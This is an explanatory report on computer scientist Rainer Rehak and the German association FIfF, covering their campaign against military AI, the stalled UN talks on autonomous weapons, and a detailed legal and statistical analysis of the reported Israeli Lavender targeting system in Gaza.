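# Rainer Rehak and FIfF on military AI, autonomous weapons and peace

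## Who are Rainer Rehak and FIfF, and what weapons do they want banned?

Rainer Rehak is a Berlin computer scientist who studies how computing affects society. He co-chairs FIfF, the Forum of Computer Professionals for Peace and Societal Responsibility (Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung). This German association has opposed the military use of computers since 1984. Since 2024, Rehak's work on war has focused on Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to press reports, marks people in Gaza for killing. He argues that using such systems should count as a war crime. FIfF makes the same demand and five others, ranging from a ban on cyberweapons to a halt on all military AI.

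Rehak belongs to a research group on digitalisation, sustainability and participation at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, according to the biography accompanying his 2026 conference talk, *AI as moral red herring in warfare*. He studied computer science and philosophy in Berlin and Hong Kong, earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Berlin with a thesis on IT security and data protection, and has appeared as an expert before the Bundestag (the German parliament) and the Constitutional Court. Much of this work is not about weapons. In 2020, for example, he spoke for FIfF at a Bundestag hearing on a bill to digitise family benefits. He objected that applicants could start the system but could not then see into it or intervene. The association's journal, FIfF-Kommunikation, printed his criticism that year.

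FIfF has about 700 members, most of them in IT jobs, from electronics technicians to professors of theoretical computer science, according to its donation-platform profile, *Forum InformatikerInnen f. Frieden & Verantwortung*. The founders came together because the United States was stationing computer-supported nuclear missiles in West Germany, according to a 2019 account in FIfF's journal. The anniversary issue, FIfF-Kommunikation (2024), opens by describing the initiative's aims: to tell the public how state programmes for information technology contribute to weapons, to strengthen computer scientists' sense of responsibility, and to develop alternatives to military research.

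### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An attack involves finding a possible target, identifying it, estimating the harm to civilians nearby, approving the strike and releasing the weapon. Armies can use AI at several of these steps. An autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but a person formally decides. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, sorts known systems along similar lines. It lists Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles until it finds something to hit), under "autonomy", and Lavender under "insight", meaning the use of AI to draw inferences from data, for instance to classify people.

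The same software can be part of an autonomous weapon or count as decision support. Suppose an army has a program that labels people as fighters. If the label directly triggers a drone's missile, the drone is an autonomous weapon. If an officer must first click "approve" on each name, the program is decision support, even if the officer approves every name and sees nothing except the program's output. A treaty that defines autonomous weapons by the absence of human intervention would cover the first system but not the second.

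Human Rights Watch describes how such approval can become a formality. People tend to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. They often cannot see how the software reached a result or what data it used, and armies buy these systems for their speed, which leaves little time to check. An officer in that position applies the law to information he or she cannot verify. An officer with time, separate intelligence and real freedom to refuse can still catch errors that an autonomous weapon would act on. How close a decision-support system comes to an autonomous weapon therefore has to be established case by case, but inspectors working under a ban on autonomous weapons would have no mandate to investigate it.

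### From armed drones to the Peace Memorandum

FIfF's current demands grew out of older campaigns. In *Frau von der Leyen, verzichten Sie auf Cyberwaffen für die Bundeswehr!* (2015), an appeal to the then defence minister, FIfF asked the government to renounce cyberweapons for the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, and to work for an international ban.

The criticism had extended from weapons to the software behind them by May 2019, when Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a Bremen computer scientist who often writes for FIfF on war, gave evidence to a Bundestag commission on AI. In *Ein kurzer Einblick in die Arbeit der Enquête-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kreowski (2019) argued that armed drones already flew and searched for targets by themselves, leaving only the decision to fire to a pilot. He said the automatically prepared target information was so suggestive that the pilot had very little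 left to decide, and cited the large number of civilians killed in past drone strikes. Those deaths are weak evidence that the target information sways pilots, since civilians also die when the intelligence is bad or when commanders accept their deaths in advance. But Kreowski's policy conclusion does not depend on this claim. He saw no great technical or ethical difference between autonomous and nearly autonomous weapons, and wanted arms control to cover both, along with future AI-supported weapons.

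In 2020 the Bundestag was about to decide whether to arm five Heron TP drones that Germany had leased from Israel for more than a billion euros. FIfF and ten other organisations in the Working Group Against Armed Drones demanded no weapons for the Heron TP, closure of the US air base at Ramstein (through which, Kreowski wrote, American drone strikes ran), an end to the development of a European armed drone, and an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In an open letter to members of parliament, which FIfF-Kommunikation also printed, Kreowski wrote for the board that supporters justified arming the drones as protection for soldiers abroad, but that to FIfF's knowledge enemy attacks had killed no German soldier in ten years. He also called armed drones a preliminary stage of autonomous ones, and asked what the government's promise never to use autonomous drones would be worth once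 they existed and somebody said that soldiers needed them for protection.

Several FIfF members were among the first to sign a researchers' appeal with similar aims, FIfF-Kommunikation's *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021), and in April 2024 FIfF and two partner groups published a joint position paper on Lavender. FIfF then issued its Peace Memorandum, *Informatiker:innen für Frieden* ("Computer scientists for peace"), for its fortieth anniversary. The memorandum is undated, but the editorial in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Nachhaltigkeit in der IT* (2025), the March 2025 issue, presents it as an initiative that followed the anniversary conference, and the issue prints it in full. The conference took place in Bremerhaven from 25 to 27 October 2024, according to FIfF's call for participation, so the memorandum dates from the winter of 2024–25. At the bottom, FIfF names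 three contacts: Kreowski, Rehak and Stefan Hügel, the association's chair in early 2025. Rehak's listing shows that he publicly supports the memorandum, but doesn't establish that he wrote it.

### The six demands

FIfF first calls for international agreements to control all weapons that rely on information technology, with the aim of far-reaching disarmament. FIfF also writes that almost every modern weapon system now contains such technology, so these controls would apply to nearly all modern weapons.

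FIfF also wants a ban on offensive cyberweapons, which it defines as malicious software whose use physically destroys systems or technically disables them, especially systems on which life depends. This clearly includes software that shuts down a power grid. FIfF deplores the military use of computing for espionage too, but its definition of cyberweapons doesn't cover software that only spies.

The third demand is a ban on lethal drones and autonomous weapons. FIfF has historically grouped the two together, but they differ because a pilot on the ground steers most armed drones and decides when to fire. FIfF also rejects every weapon system for which nobody can clearly assign responsibility. This criterion doesn't mention autonomy, so depending on how strictly one reads "clearly", it could cover many systems with a human operator.

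FIfF's fourth demand goes beyond weapons to the software and sensors around them. It calls for an end to further development of military systems for reconnaissance, surveillance, decision-making and support. This would apply to a program like Lavender while engineers were still building it, no matter who later approved the targets. On a plain reading, it would also stop work on a better radar for detecting incoming missiles, because FIfF makes no exception for defence.

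FIfF's fifth demand, a moratorium on the application of AI in military systems, covers existing systems, which a stop to development would leave in service. FIfF argues that nobody should use potentially uncontrollable technology in war. Human Rights Watch, together with the campaign Stop Killer Robots, asks for a narrower moratorium, an immediate one on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Human Rights Watch says that to end it, states would have to keep unlawfully gathered or unreliable data out of targeting, hold systems to a speed and scale that people can follow, and make sure that life-and-death decisions are not automatic in practice. FIfF sets no such conditions. Its moratorium would also cover a program that predicts when a truck needs new brakes, where the worry about uncontrollable technology hardly applies. The narrower moratorium is therefore easier to defend, and it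 still covers AI that supports targeting decisions.

Finally, FIfF wants states to classify "targeted" killing (FIfF's quotation marks) with the help of AI as a war crime. The demand covers attacks on individuals, especially those that also kill additional civilians. Unlike the previous two demands, this one concerns what people do with a system, and it would make them liable to prosecution.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would meet only about half of the third demand and none of the others. It would not cover remotely piloted drones, cyberweapons or decision-support systems.

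### The UN talks and the German position

Even that half is some way off. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In October 2026 seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable with a draft by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as a sign of broad support for controls.

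The decisive conference ran in Geneva from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed over the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so the tone is partisan. Supporters of a treaty had started from a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. They first gave way to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", then, around two in the morning, to a text that still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the same outcome, two more years of talks and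 no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nonetheless called it a "significant achievement".

Germany sided with the treaty's supporters, a change from 2019. That year, according to Kreowski, a foreign ministry official told the Bundestag commission that the government favoured a ban on autonomous attack weapons but would not join the states calling for one, because it feared losing influence over the opponents. On 22 October 2026, Germany joined some 50 states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

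The German federal government (Bundesregierung), however, supports a ban only on fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. Its *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), which answers questions from the far-right AfD, distinguishes these from weapons with autonomous functions under human control, for which the government wants rules, and from weapons with automated functions.

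That scheme does not cover decision support, and the government was reluctant to discuss it when opposition members asked. In *Einsatz von KI-gestützten Zielsystemen im militärischen Kontext und völkerrechtliche Implikationen*, Vogtschmidt, Becker and colleagues (2025) put twelve questions on AI targeting to the government for the Left party. They asked, among other things, what it knew about Lavender, whether an algorithm may define who is a "militant" without human verification, and whether knowingly accepting up to 100 civilian deaths in one attack is unlawful. In its reply of January 2026, under the same title, the Bundesregierung said it knew in principle that Israeli forces use AI alongside manual analysis to record and pre-screen possible targets, but had no further details. It answered the legal questions together, saying that existing international law applies, that human control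 is of central importance, and that states must review new weapons themselves because neither the UN nor the EU has a mechanism for a final review. It took no position on the 100 deaths and did not say how much checking a person must do before an approval counts as human control, which is the central question for a system like Lavender.

States discuss decision support at the UN separately from autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for informal exchanges on military AI that the General Assembly had convened for June 2026. The briefing leaves out autonomous weapons because Human Rights Watch already supports a treaty on them.

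### The national-defence objection

The case against a moratorium is strongest for the countries closest to the war. Human Rights Watch itself describes how AI-enabled target recognition and weapon guidance are shaping Russia's war against Ukraine, and lists both a Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, and a Russian one, the Zala Lancet. If the defender gives up such weapons on principle while the attacker keeps them, the defender loses soldiers and territory as a result. The German government reasons similarly. When the AfD asked what lessons it had drawn from the long dispute over arming drones, the government replied that the armed forces need AI-supported weapons for their defence capability, and that credible deterrence, including through AI-supported loitering munitions, is essential to Germany's security. Kreowski's 2020 warning has partly come true, since the government still rejects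 fully autonomous weapons but has embraced many that are close to full autonomy.

At a public discussion in May 2025, recorded in dig.watch's *Pre 10* (2025), Benjamin Tallis of the German defence company Helsing defended autonomous weapons as an extension of existing command and control. He said that commanders have always delegated limited tasks to subordinates and now delegate some of them to machines. He also argued that democracies must not fall behind authoritarian states. Anja Kaspersen of the engineers' association IEEE disagreed with the comparison between machines and subordinates. She said that AI reorganises how an army reaches decisions and that a commander's intent is hard to translate for a machine. Unlike a machine, a subordinate can also refuse an unlawful order and can stand trial for obeying it, which matters for FIfF's criterion of responsibility.

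FIfF has answered the defence argument only in part. In the 2020 letter, Kreowski wrote that armed drones do not serve national defence, because they would probably not be allowed to fly in European airspace and work abroad only where the enemy has no functioning air defence. That was a fair point about the large, slow Heron TP, but it does not apply to the small, cheap drones that both armies use in Ukraine. In the memorandum, FIfF condemns Russia's war of aggression, warns that it could grow into a world war, and calls for ceasefires and disarmament, but does not say how a country under attack should defend itself in the meantime. Hügel, writing in the issue that printed the memorandum, mocked the idea that the Russians were at the door "once again" and objected to the cost of rearmament, pointing out that spending 5 percent of GDP on arms would take 40 to 50 percent of the federal budget.

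Christiane Floyd, FIfF's founding chair, came closer to the difficulty in her anniversary address. According to FIfF-Kommunikation, she said that FIfF faces its founding mission anew, and that part of the task is to combine the ability to defend oneself with an orientation towards peace. The memorandum contains no sign of that combination. FIfF's better reply may be the argument about escalation. Kreowski made it briefly in 2020, when he wrote that such weapons drive the arms race, and Christoph Marischka of the Information Center on Militarization, a partner of FIfF, develops it in *Krieg, KI und Kontrollverlust*. He reports that drone makers speak of producing thousands or tens of thousands of drones a month. He thinks these numbers rule out individual human control, and he complains that nobody in those circles considers the risks of an AI-controlled swarm on the border between NATO and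 Russia.

The escalation argument is strongest for a moratorium that binds both sides and much weaker for one that Germany would observe alone. FIfF does not say in the memorandum which it means. A moratorium that includes Russia looks unlikely, since in Geneva Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate".

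## How does Rehak say Lavender works, and why does he reject the term "targeted killing"?

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from a single article, *‘Lavender’*, by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024). It appeared on 3 April 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Abraham reported what six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers had told him about the bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. All six had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

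FIfF's position paper *Targeted Killing* (2024) followed on 29 April. FIfF, the Working Group Against Armed Drones and the Information Center on Militarization (Informationsstelle Militarisierung) took their facts about Lavender from Abraham and added material on the American drone war. An editor's note to the English version, Berliner Gazette's *The Myth of 'Targeted Killing'*, names Rehak as FIfF's representative, alongside Susanne Grabenhorst, Christian Heck and Christoph Marischka. Rehak gave his own account in a talk on 12 May 2026. The data-protection association Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz hosted the talk and summarised it in *Grundrechtsschutz im Ausnahmezustand* (2026). He too relied on published investigations, whistleblower interviews and internal documents.

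### The denial and later research

The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) rejects the central claim. It told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. According to the IDF, analysts must examine every target independently, and commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike.

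The claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) concludes that this was either Lavender or a program built on the same technology. But the officer also stressed, as the IDF does, that people make the final decisions. Because the presentation predates the war, it cannot show how carefully analysts checked names in October 2023. The evidence on that point consists of conflicting accounts from six unnamed officers and the military.

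Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military uses a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?", the reported program for tracking people to their homes, but it could not establish when and where the military used any of these tools, or how much other intelligence went into the decisions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without full access to the systems. *AI-based Targeting* (2024), a set of conference slides from Informationsstelle Militarisierung, a signatory of the position paper, quotes Der Spiegel's question whether the informants knew enough about the technology. This doubt matters most for what they said about Lavender's training, since an officer needs no technical knowledge to report how long he spent on each name.

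### From surveillance data to a bombed house

The reported process begins with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 listed data that a "target machine" of this kind could use, including phone contacts, photos and social-media connections. The summary of Rehak's talk adds family relationships, payments and genetic samples, and is this report's only source for the last two.

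Engineers then give the software records of people they regard as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program finds characteristics these people share and looks for them in the rest of the population. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2023 presentation described a method called positive-unlabeled learning, in which some records are labeled "militant" and the rest are unlabeled. The program therefore has no confirmed civilians to learn from. Suspicious characteristics in the commander's book include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. Many civilians also change phones and move in wartime.

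Independent evidence can be used to test the results, so Human Rights Watch is somewhat too harsh in saying that the method depends largely on guesswork when applied to a whole population. But a better test would not correct bad training examples, and a program trained on people who are not militants will look for others who communicate as they do. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

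Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a number from 1 to 100, which Rehak calls the militant score. Officers set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold".

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's list without looking at the intelligence behind it. One check remained for suspected junior militants. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, confirming that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not catch men whom Lavender had wrongly marked.

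Officers then entered the names into "Where's Daddy?" and similar programs, which sent an alert when a marked person came home. One officer said he once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. The tracking can also lead to the wrong person because it follows a phone. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, brother or someone else. According to the summary of his talk, Rehak added that the military locates people partly by triangulation, which estimates a phone's position from nearby cell towers, rather than by GPS. Human Rights Watch considers neither method accurate enough on its own for a precision attack.

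Three of the sources said the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save expensive ones. Such a bomb could destroy an entire building of only a few floors. One source explained that the army would not attack a junior target who lived in a high-rise, because hitting a single floor required a more expensive weapon. The IDF replied that the clear majority of its munitions were guided. That could be true of the air campaign as a whole even if the sources are right about junior targets.

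The army also set in advance how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. One source put the limit for a junior target in the first weeks at 20, and another put it at 15. B. said it fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The army accepted far more civilian deaths in strikes on senior commanders. A source told +972 Magazine that the army had authorised the deaths of about 300 civilians to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded a Hamas brigade. By comparison, an American general who helped direct the air war against Islamic State said he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

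In the summary of Rehak's talk, the limit depends on the militant score, so that a lower score permits fewer civilian deaths, but Abraham's sources say it depends on rank. Score and rank are different, since the army may be certain that one man is a foot soldier and unsure whether another is a commander. Rehak may have had further evidence, or the summary may have merged the two.

### What the 90 percent figure leaves open

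Before the army approved automatic use of the list, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it had identified 90 percent correctly. If the same rate held for the 37,000 people on the list at its peak, 3,700 were wrongly marked.

The error rate from the original test may well not have held. B. said that the size of the list changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar". Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so a larger share of the additions will usually be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a list has 10,000 names and 1,000 are wrong. Officers lower the threshold, the list doubles to 20,000, and half of the additions are wrong. The list now contains 6,000 wrong names, or 30 percent, but an officer who still relied on the original test would assume 10 percent.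 Abraham does not report which threshold applied when staff drew the sample, or whether anyone repeated the test.

It is also unclear what counted as correct. FIfF and its partners point out that nobody outside the military knows the method or the legal standards behind the check. If the staff consulted the same phone data that produced the score, they would have tended to confirm it. Abraham at one point describes the check as measuring affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the remaining 10 percent as people outside its military wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government would be a correct identification under the first description but an error under the second.

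Estimates of Hamas's strength allow a rough check of the 90 percent accuracy rate. Bruce Hoffman of the Council on Foreign Relations cites American officials who put the group at 9,000 to 12,000 fighters later in the war, about half its initial strength, which implies that it began with 18,000 to 24,000. Even if Lavender had found every one of them, a list of 37,000 would include at least 13,000 other people, or 35 percent. Some of these could have belonged to Islamic Jihad, which Lavender also covers. The Jerusalem Post uses an upper estimate of 40,000 to 45,000 Hamas fighters, which would make 90 percent accuracy possible. The accuracy rate therefore depends heavily on how broadly the military defines a Hamas fighter.

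The position paper reproduces most of Abraham's figures, but not always carefully. It says Lavender marked up to 37,000 people "on some days". Readers could take this to mean 37,000 new names in a day, but B. was giving the size of the whole pool at its peak. The paper also merges the changing limits on civilian deaths into a single range of 5 to 20. It presents as a finding that most of the dead were women and children, but the officer it cites was describing a hypothetical case of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. These slips make the paper less reliable as a source on Lavender, though they don't affect its main argument.

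### The "large, imprecise bomb"

A targeted killing is the planned killing of a chosen individual by a state. In his 2026 talk, Rehak argued that the term no longer fits when a system produces thousands of targets with an error rate that the military has already factored in. He said such errors are not regrettable exceptions, because the program recognises rough patterns and some people who fit a pattern will always be the wrong ones. One of Abraham's sources described the army's attitude similarly: "Mistakes were treated statistically."

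FIfF and its partners had made the same point in 2024, when they wrote that systems like Lavender ultimately work no differently from a large, imprecise bomb. They argued that soldiers who know this cannot hand over responsibility for killing to the machine. They based their demand that states outlaw such killing as a war crime partly on this point.

The groups trace this practice to the American "war on terror", and especially to signature strikes, which target people whose identity is not fully known but whose behaviour suggests they are militants. According to the position paper, President George W. Bush first approved these strikes in Pakistan in 2008, and the United States later permitted them in Afghanistan, Yemen and Somalia. The groups also cite the case of Zabet Amanullah, an Afghan civilian killed during an election campaign because American drone operators were targeting a phone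 number listed under a Taliban leader. B. described nearly the same mistake when explaining that militants passed on their phones. Rehak, too, presented Lavender as a development of existing practice.

The groups go further and call the night-time attacks on homes in Gaza signature strikes. The term doesn't strictly fit, because the army had a name for each target and used patterns to infer that the person belonged to an armed group. The comparison still supports Rehak's objection to the word "targeted", because in both kinds of attack the attacker selects people who fit a pattern, without establishing what they have done.

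Rehak's objection is weaker for senior commanders such as Nofal. The army chose Nofal as an individual, so the strike on him fits the usual definition of a targeted killing, however many other people the army was prepared to kill. The word "targeted" still obscures the strike's effects.

The bomb comparison is also limited because an imprecise bomb kills whoever is near the point of impact, while Lavender's reported errors fall on particular groups, including police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people with second-hand phones. The military could have anticipated many of these errors and looked for them, which makes the 20-second check harder to defend. But an error rate does not by itself make software worse than people. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Testing that would require the error rate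 of the older manual process, which neither B. nor the IDF gives.

### How much of the harm comes from the classifier?

A calculation based on the officer's hypothetical household separates civilian deaths caused by wrong names from those with other causes. If the army bombs 100 such homes, each containing one marked man and ten civilians, and ten of the men are wrongly marked, the strikes kill 1,010 civilians, counting those ten men. A perfect classifier would have spared the ten men and the 100 civilians with them, but the other 900 would still have died. If 30 of the men were wrongly marked, correcting every error would still leave 700 of the 1,030 civilian deaths.

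Under these assumptions, most of the deaths result from bombing people at home and from the limits that officers set, neither of which requires AI. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a later investigation, describes strikes on commanders in tunnels when the army did not know their exact position. The army dropped several 2,000-pound bombs over an area, and in at least three major strikes it killed scores of civilians and missed the commander. Mines Action Canada accordingly treats the use of explosive weapons in populated areas as a concern separate from autonomy.

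But the calculation assumes a fixed number of strikes, and Lavender's main effect may have been to increase that number. In earlier wars, officers had to build a case against each human target, and the list contained a few dozen senior figures. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. People made that decision, but they could not have compiled tens of thousands of names by hand in a few weeks. In an interview with Democracy Now!, Abraham attributed the deaths of entire families to the combination of the targeting systems and an "extremely permissive" bombing policy.

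The comparison with a bomb therefore fits the whole procedure better than the program alone. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that one can rarely judge from a military system alone whether its use is permissible, because the context and the limits on its use usually matter more. Lavender, for example, had served only as an auxiliary tool before the army approved its lists, according to Abraham's sources. If an analyst used the same score only to decide whose file to read first, an error would waste some working time. Rehak's later wording reflects this better than the position paper does, because in 2026 he compared the overall system, including the permitted deaths and the choice of munitions, to a "dumb bomb".

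Another signatory, the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2024), similarly overstated its case when it wrote that the early death toll hardly differed from what completely random bombing of a densely populated area would produce. It cites 14,800 deaths by the ceasefire of November 2023 and an IDF estimate, from about the same time, that 1,000 to 3,000 militants had been killed. If Gaza had 37,000 militants among 2.3 million people, random bombing would have killed about 240 of them among 14,800 dead. Even the lower IDF estimate is four times that, although it may include men who died in ground combat or whom the military wrongly counted as fighters. The attacks were thus probably far from random, but by the military's own estimate, 80 to 93 percent of the dead were not militants.

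It is unclear how many of these deaths began with a Lavender score, partly because Abraham's sources disagree about the timing. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save munitions. But the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. If both accounts are right, most of those attacks came before the approval, when officers still had to check the program's suggestions. Another source said that the army added everyone marked by Lavender to the tracking systems a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. In that case, the lists could have led to many more of the deaths in people's homes.

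## Is using such a system a war crime, and who is responsible?

Rehak makes his fullest legal argument in "Automating civilian harm", a 14-page paper he wrote with Taylor Kate Woodcock, a scholar of international law, for the FAccT computing conference in Montreal in June 2026. He had already presented the argument in his talk of 12 May. The summary by the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz paraphrases his conclusions.

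Rehak and FIfF tend not to distinguish three claims: that particular attacks in Gaza were war crimes, that configuring and using Lavender as the army did was unlawful in itself, and that states should make all AI-supported targeted killing a war crime. These claims need different kinds of proof. An attack can break international humanitarian law without anyone committing a war crime, because a war crime also requires a person with a guilty state of mind. Anyone who asks states to create a new crime concedes that existing law doesn't already cover all the conduct it would include.

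### The threshold, the homes and the casualty limits

Humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, take all feasible precautions, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces these duties to Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, and commanders' duties to Articles 86 and 87. Israel never joined the protocol, but the core of these rules binds every state as customary law.

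The principle of distinction applies to each person individually, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots points out that an attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Rehak objects that officers could lower the militant score at which someone became a target, and did so when they ran short of targets. Suppose a man has a score of 70. If officers lower the threshold from 75 to 65, he becomes a target although nobody has learned anything new about him. If there was enough doubt to require treating him as a civilian before the change, there still is afterwards. The army could answer that the earlier threshold was stricter than the law demands, but it would then have to show that the new one was strict enough.

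A movable threshold is not unlawful in itself, since nearly every program that sorts people by a score has one. In *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, Andersin (2025) points out that a higher threshold makes a facial recognition system miss more of the people sought, and that the right setting depends on the surroundings and on whether a person supervises the system. An army could reasonably lower the threshold if analysts then investigated every additional name. According to the summary, Rehak regards the configuration, including the ability to change the threshold, as a mass violation of humanitarian law. That goes too far if it means the setting alone, because the breach comes from combining a lower threshold with a 20-second check.

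Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour per name, 100 officers working eight-hour shifts would have needed about 46 days, which is slow but well within the means of a large army. Urgency could justify a hasty check on a man about to launch a rocket, but according to Fortune (2024), the officers in Abraham's investigation considered most people on the list unimportant.

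Precaution also covers the time, place and weapon. The sources said that the army attacked men at home because they were easier to find there. That is a military reason, but it meant bombing buildings where their families lived. The legal scholars Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer add in *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that a long time sometimes passed between the alert and the bombing, so strikes killed whole families after the target had left. Checking the tracking data again before releasing the bomb would have taken little effort. The summary of Rehak's talk also points to a contradiction in the choice of weapon, because the army permitted the fewest civilian deaths for junior targets but used its less precise bombs on them.

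A separate dispute is whether the army may attack a militant in bed. Wiese and Langer argue that if Hamas fighters lack the status of combatants, the army may attack them only while they are taking part in hostilities, and so not while they sleep. This is stricter than the 2009 guidance of the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which a member of an armed group whose continuing role is to fight remains a target between operations. That guidance makes a sleeping fighter a lawful target, but usually not a sleeping police officer. On either view, harm to the family counts in full as harm to civilians.

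How much the family counts is a question of proportionality, and Rehak objects to the limits on civilian deaths that the Israeli army fixed in advance. American doctrine has a similar limit, the "non-combatant casualty value". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, takes its thresholds for civilian harm from that doctrine. A limit can protect civilians if officers must ask a superior before exceeding it, but it becomes a problem when they treat everything below it as approved. A limit of 15 would allow as many civilian deaths for killing a man who guards a warehouse as for killing a man who is assembling a rocket for tomorrow, although the military advantage is very different. Marischka, whose organisation signed the 2024 position paper, writes that the law requires civilian harm to be weighed against military advantage separately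 for each attack that endangers civilians. He concedes that no rule expressly says a human must do this, but calls the idea of delegating it to a machine an extreme minority view.

Informed observers disagree about whether Israel's strikes were lawful. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, said that accepting 15 or 20 deaths for each junior operative could, if the reports are true, make many of the strikes war crimes, according to The Business Standard's *Israel accused of ‘AI-assisted genocide’ in Gaza*. GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026) reports that American officials who had analysed the Israeli approach told the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that Israel had not broken the laws of armed conflict, though they saw it leaning towards autonomous processes. The officials may have seen classified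 material, but their government is Israel's main arms supplier. If the limits were as Abraham's sources describe them, Saul's view is more convincing, because it is hard to see how the military advantage of killing one low-ranking man could routinely outweigh 15 lives.

### Intent and knowledge

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the overall military advantage. Under the statute's general rule, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know it will follow in the ordinary course of events.

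Rehak's point that errors are part of how such a system works is most useful legally when applied to a commander who approves a whole list of targets. An officer who approves one name from a list he believes to be 90 percent accurate thinks the man is probably a militant. If the man turns out to be a shopkeeper, the officer has made a mistake, perhaps a careless one, but he did not intend to attack a civilian. If every name on the list has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that 100 strikes all hit militants is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. The commander can therefore be practically certain that some strikes will hit the wrong man, even without knowing which ones.

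Knowing that some strikes will hit the wrong people is not enough to make a commander guilty of a war crime. Every army that bombs for long enough knows this, and if that knowledge counted as intent, every long air campaign would be criminal. Guilt depends on how the commander responds to the errors. Dropping a check that would have caught many of them is reckless, but courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a general in the siege of Sarajevo, while most lawyers read the Rome Statute as requiring more.

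The casualty limits give a prosecutor better evidence. An officer who calculates that a strike will kill 12 members of a household cannot claim that their deaths were unexpected, so the question becomes whether 12 was clearly excessive. However, the Rome Statute lists the crime of excessive harm only for international armed conflicts, and according to Wiese and Langer, Israel and many others do not regard the war with Hamas as one. If the court agreed, its prosecutor would have to prove that the attack was aimed at civilians, which is much harder.

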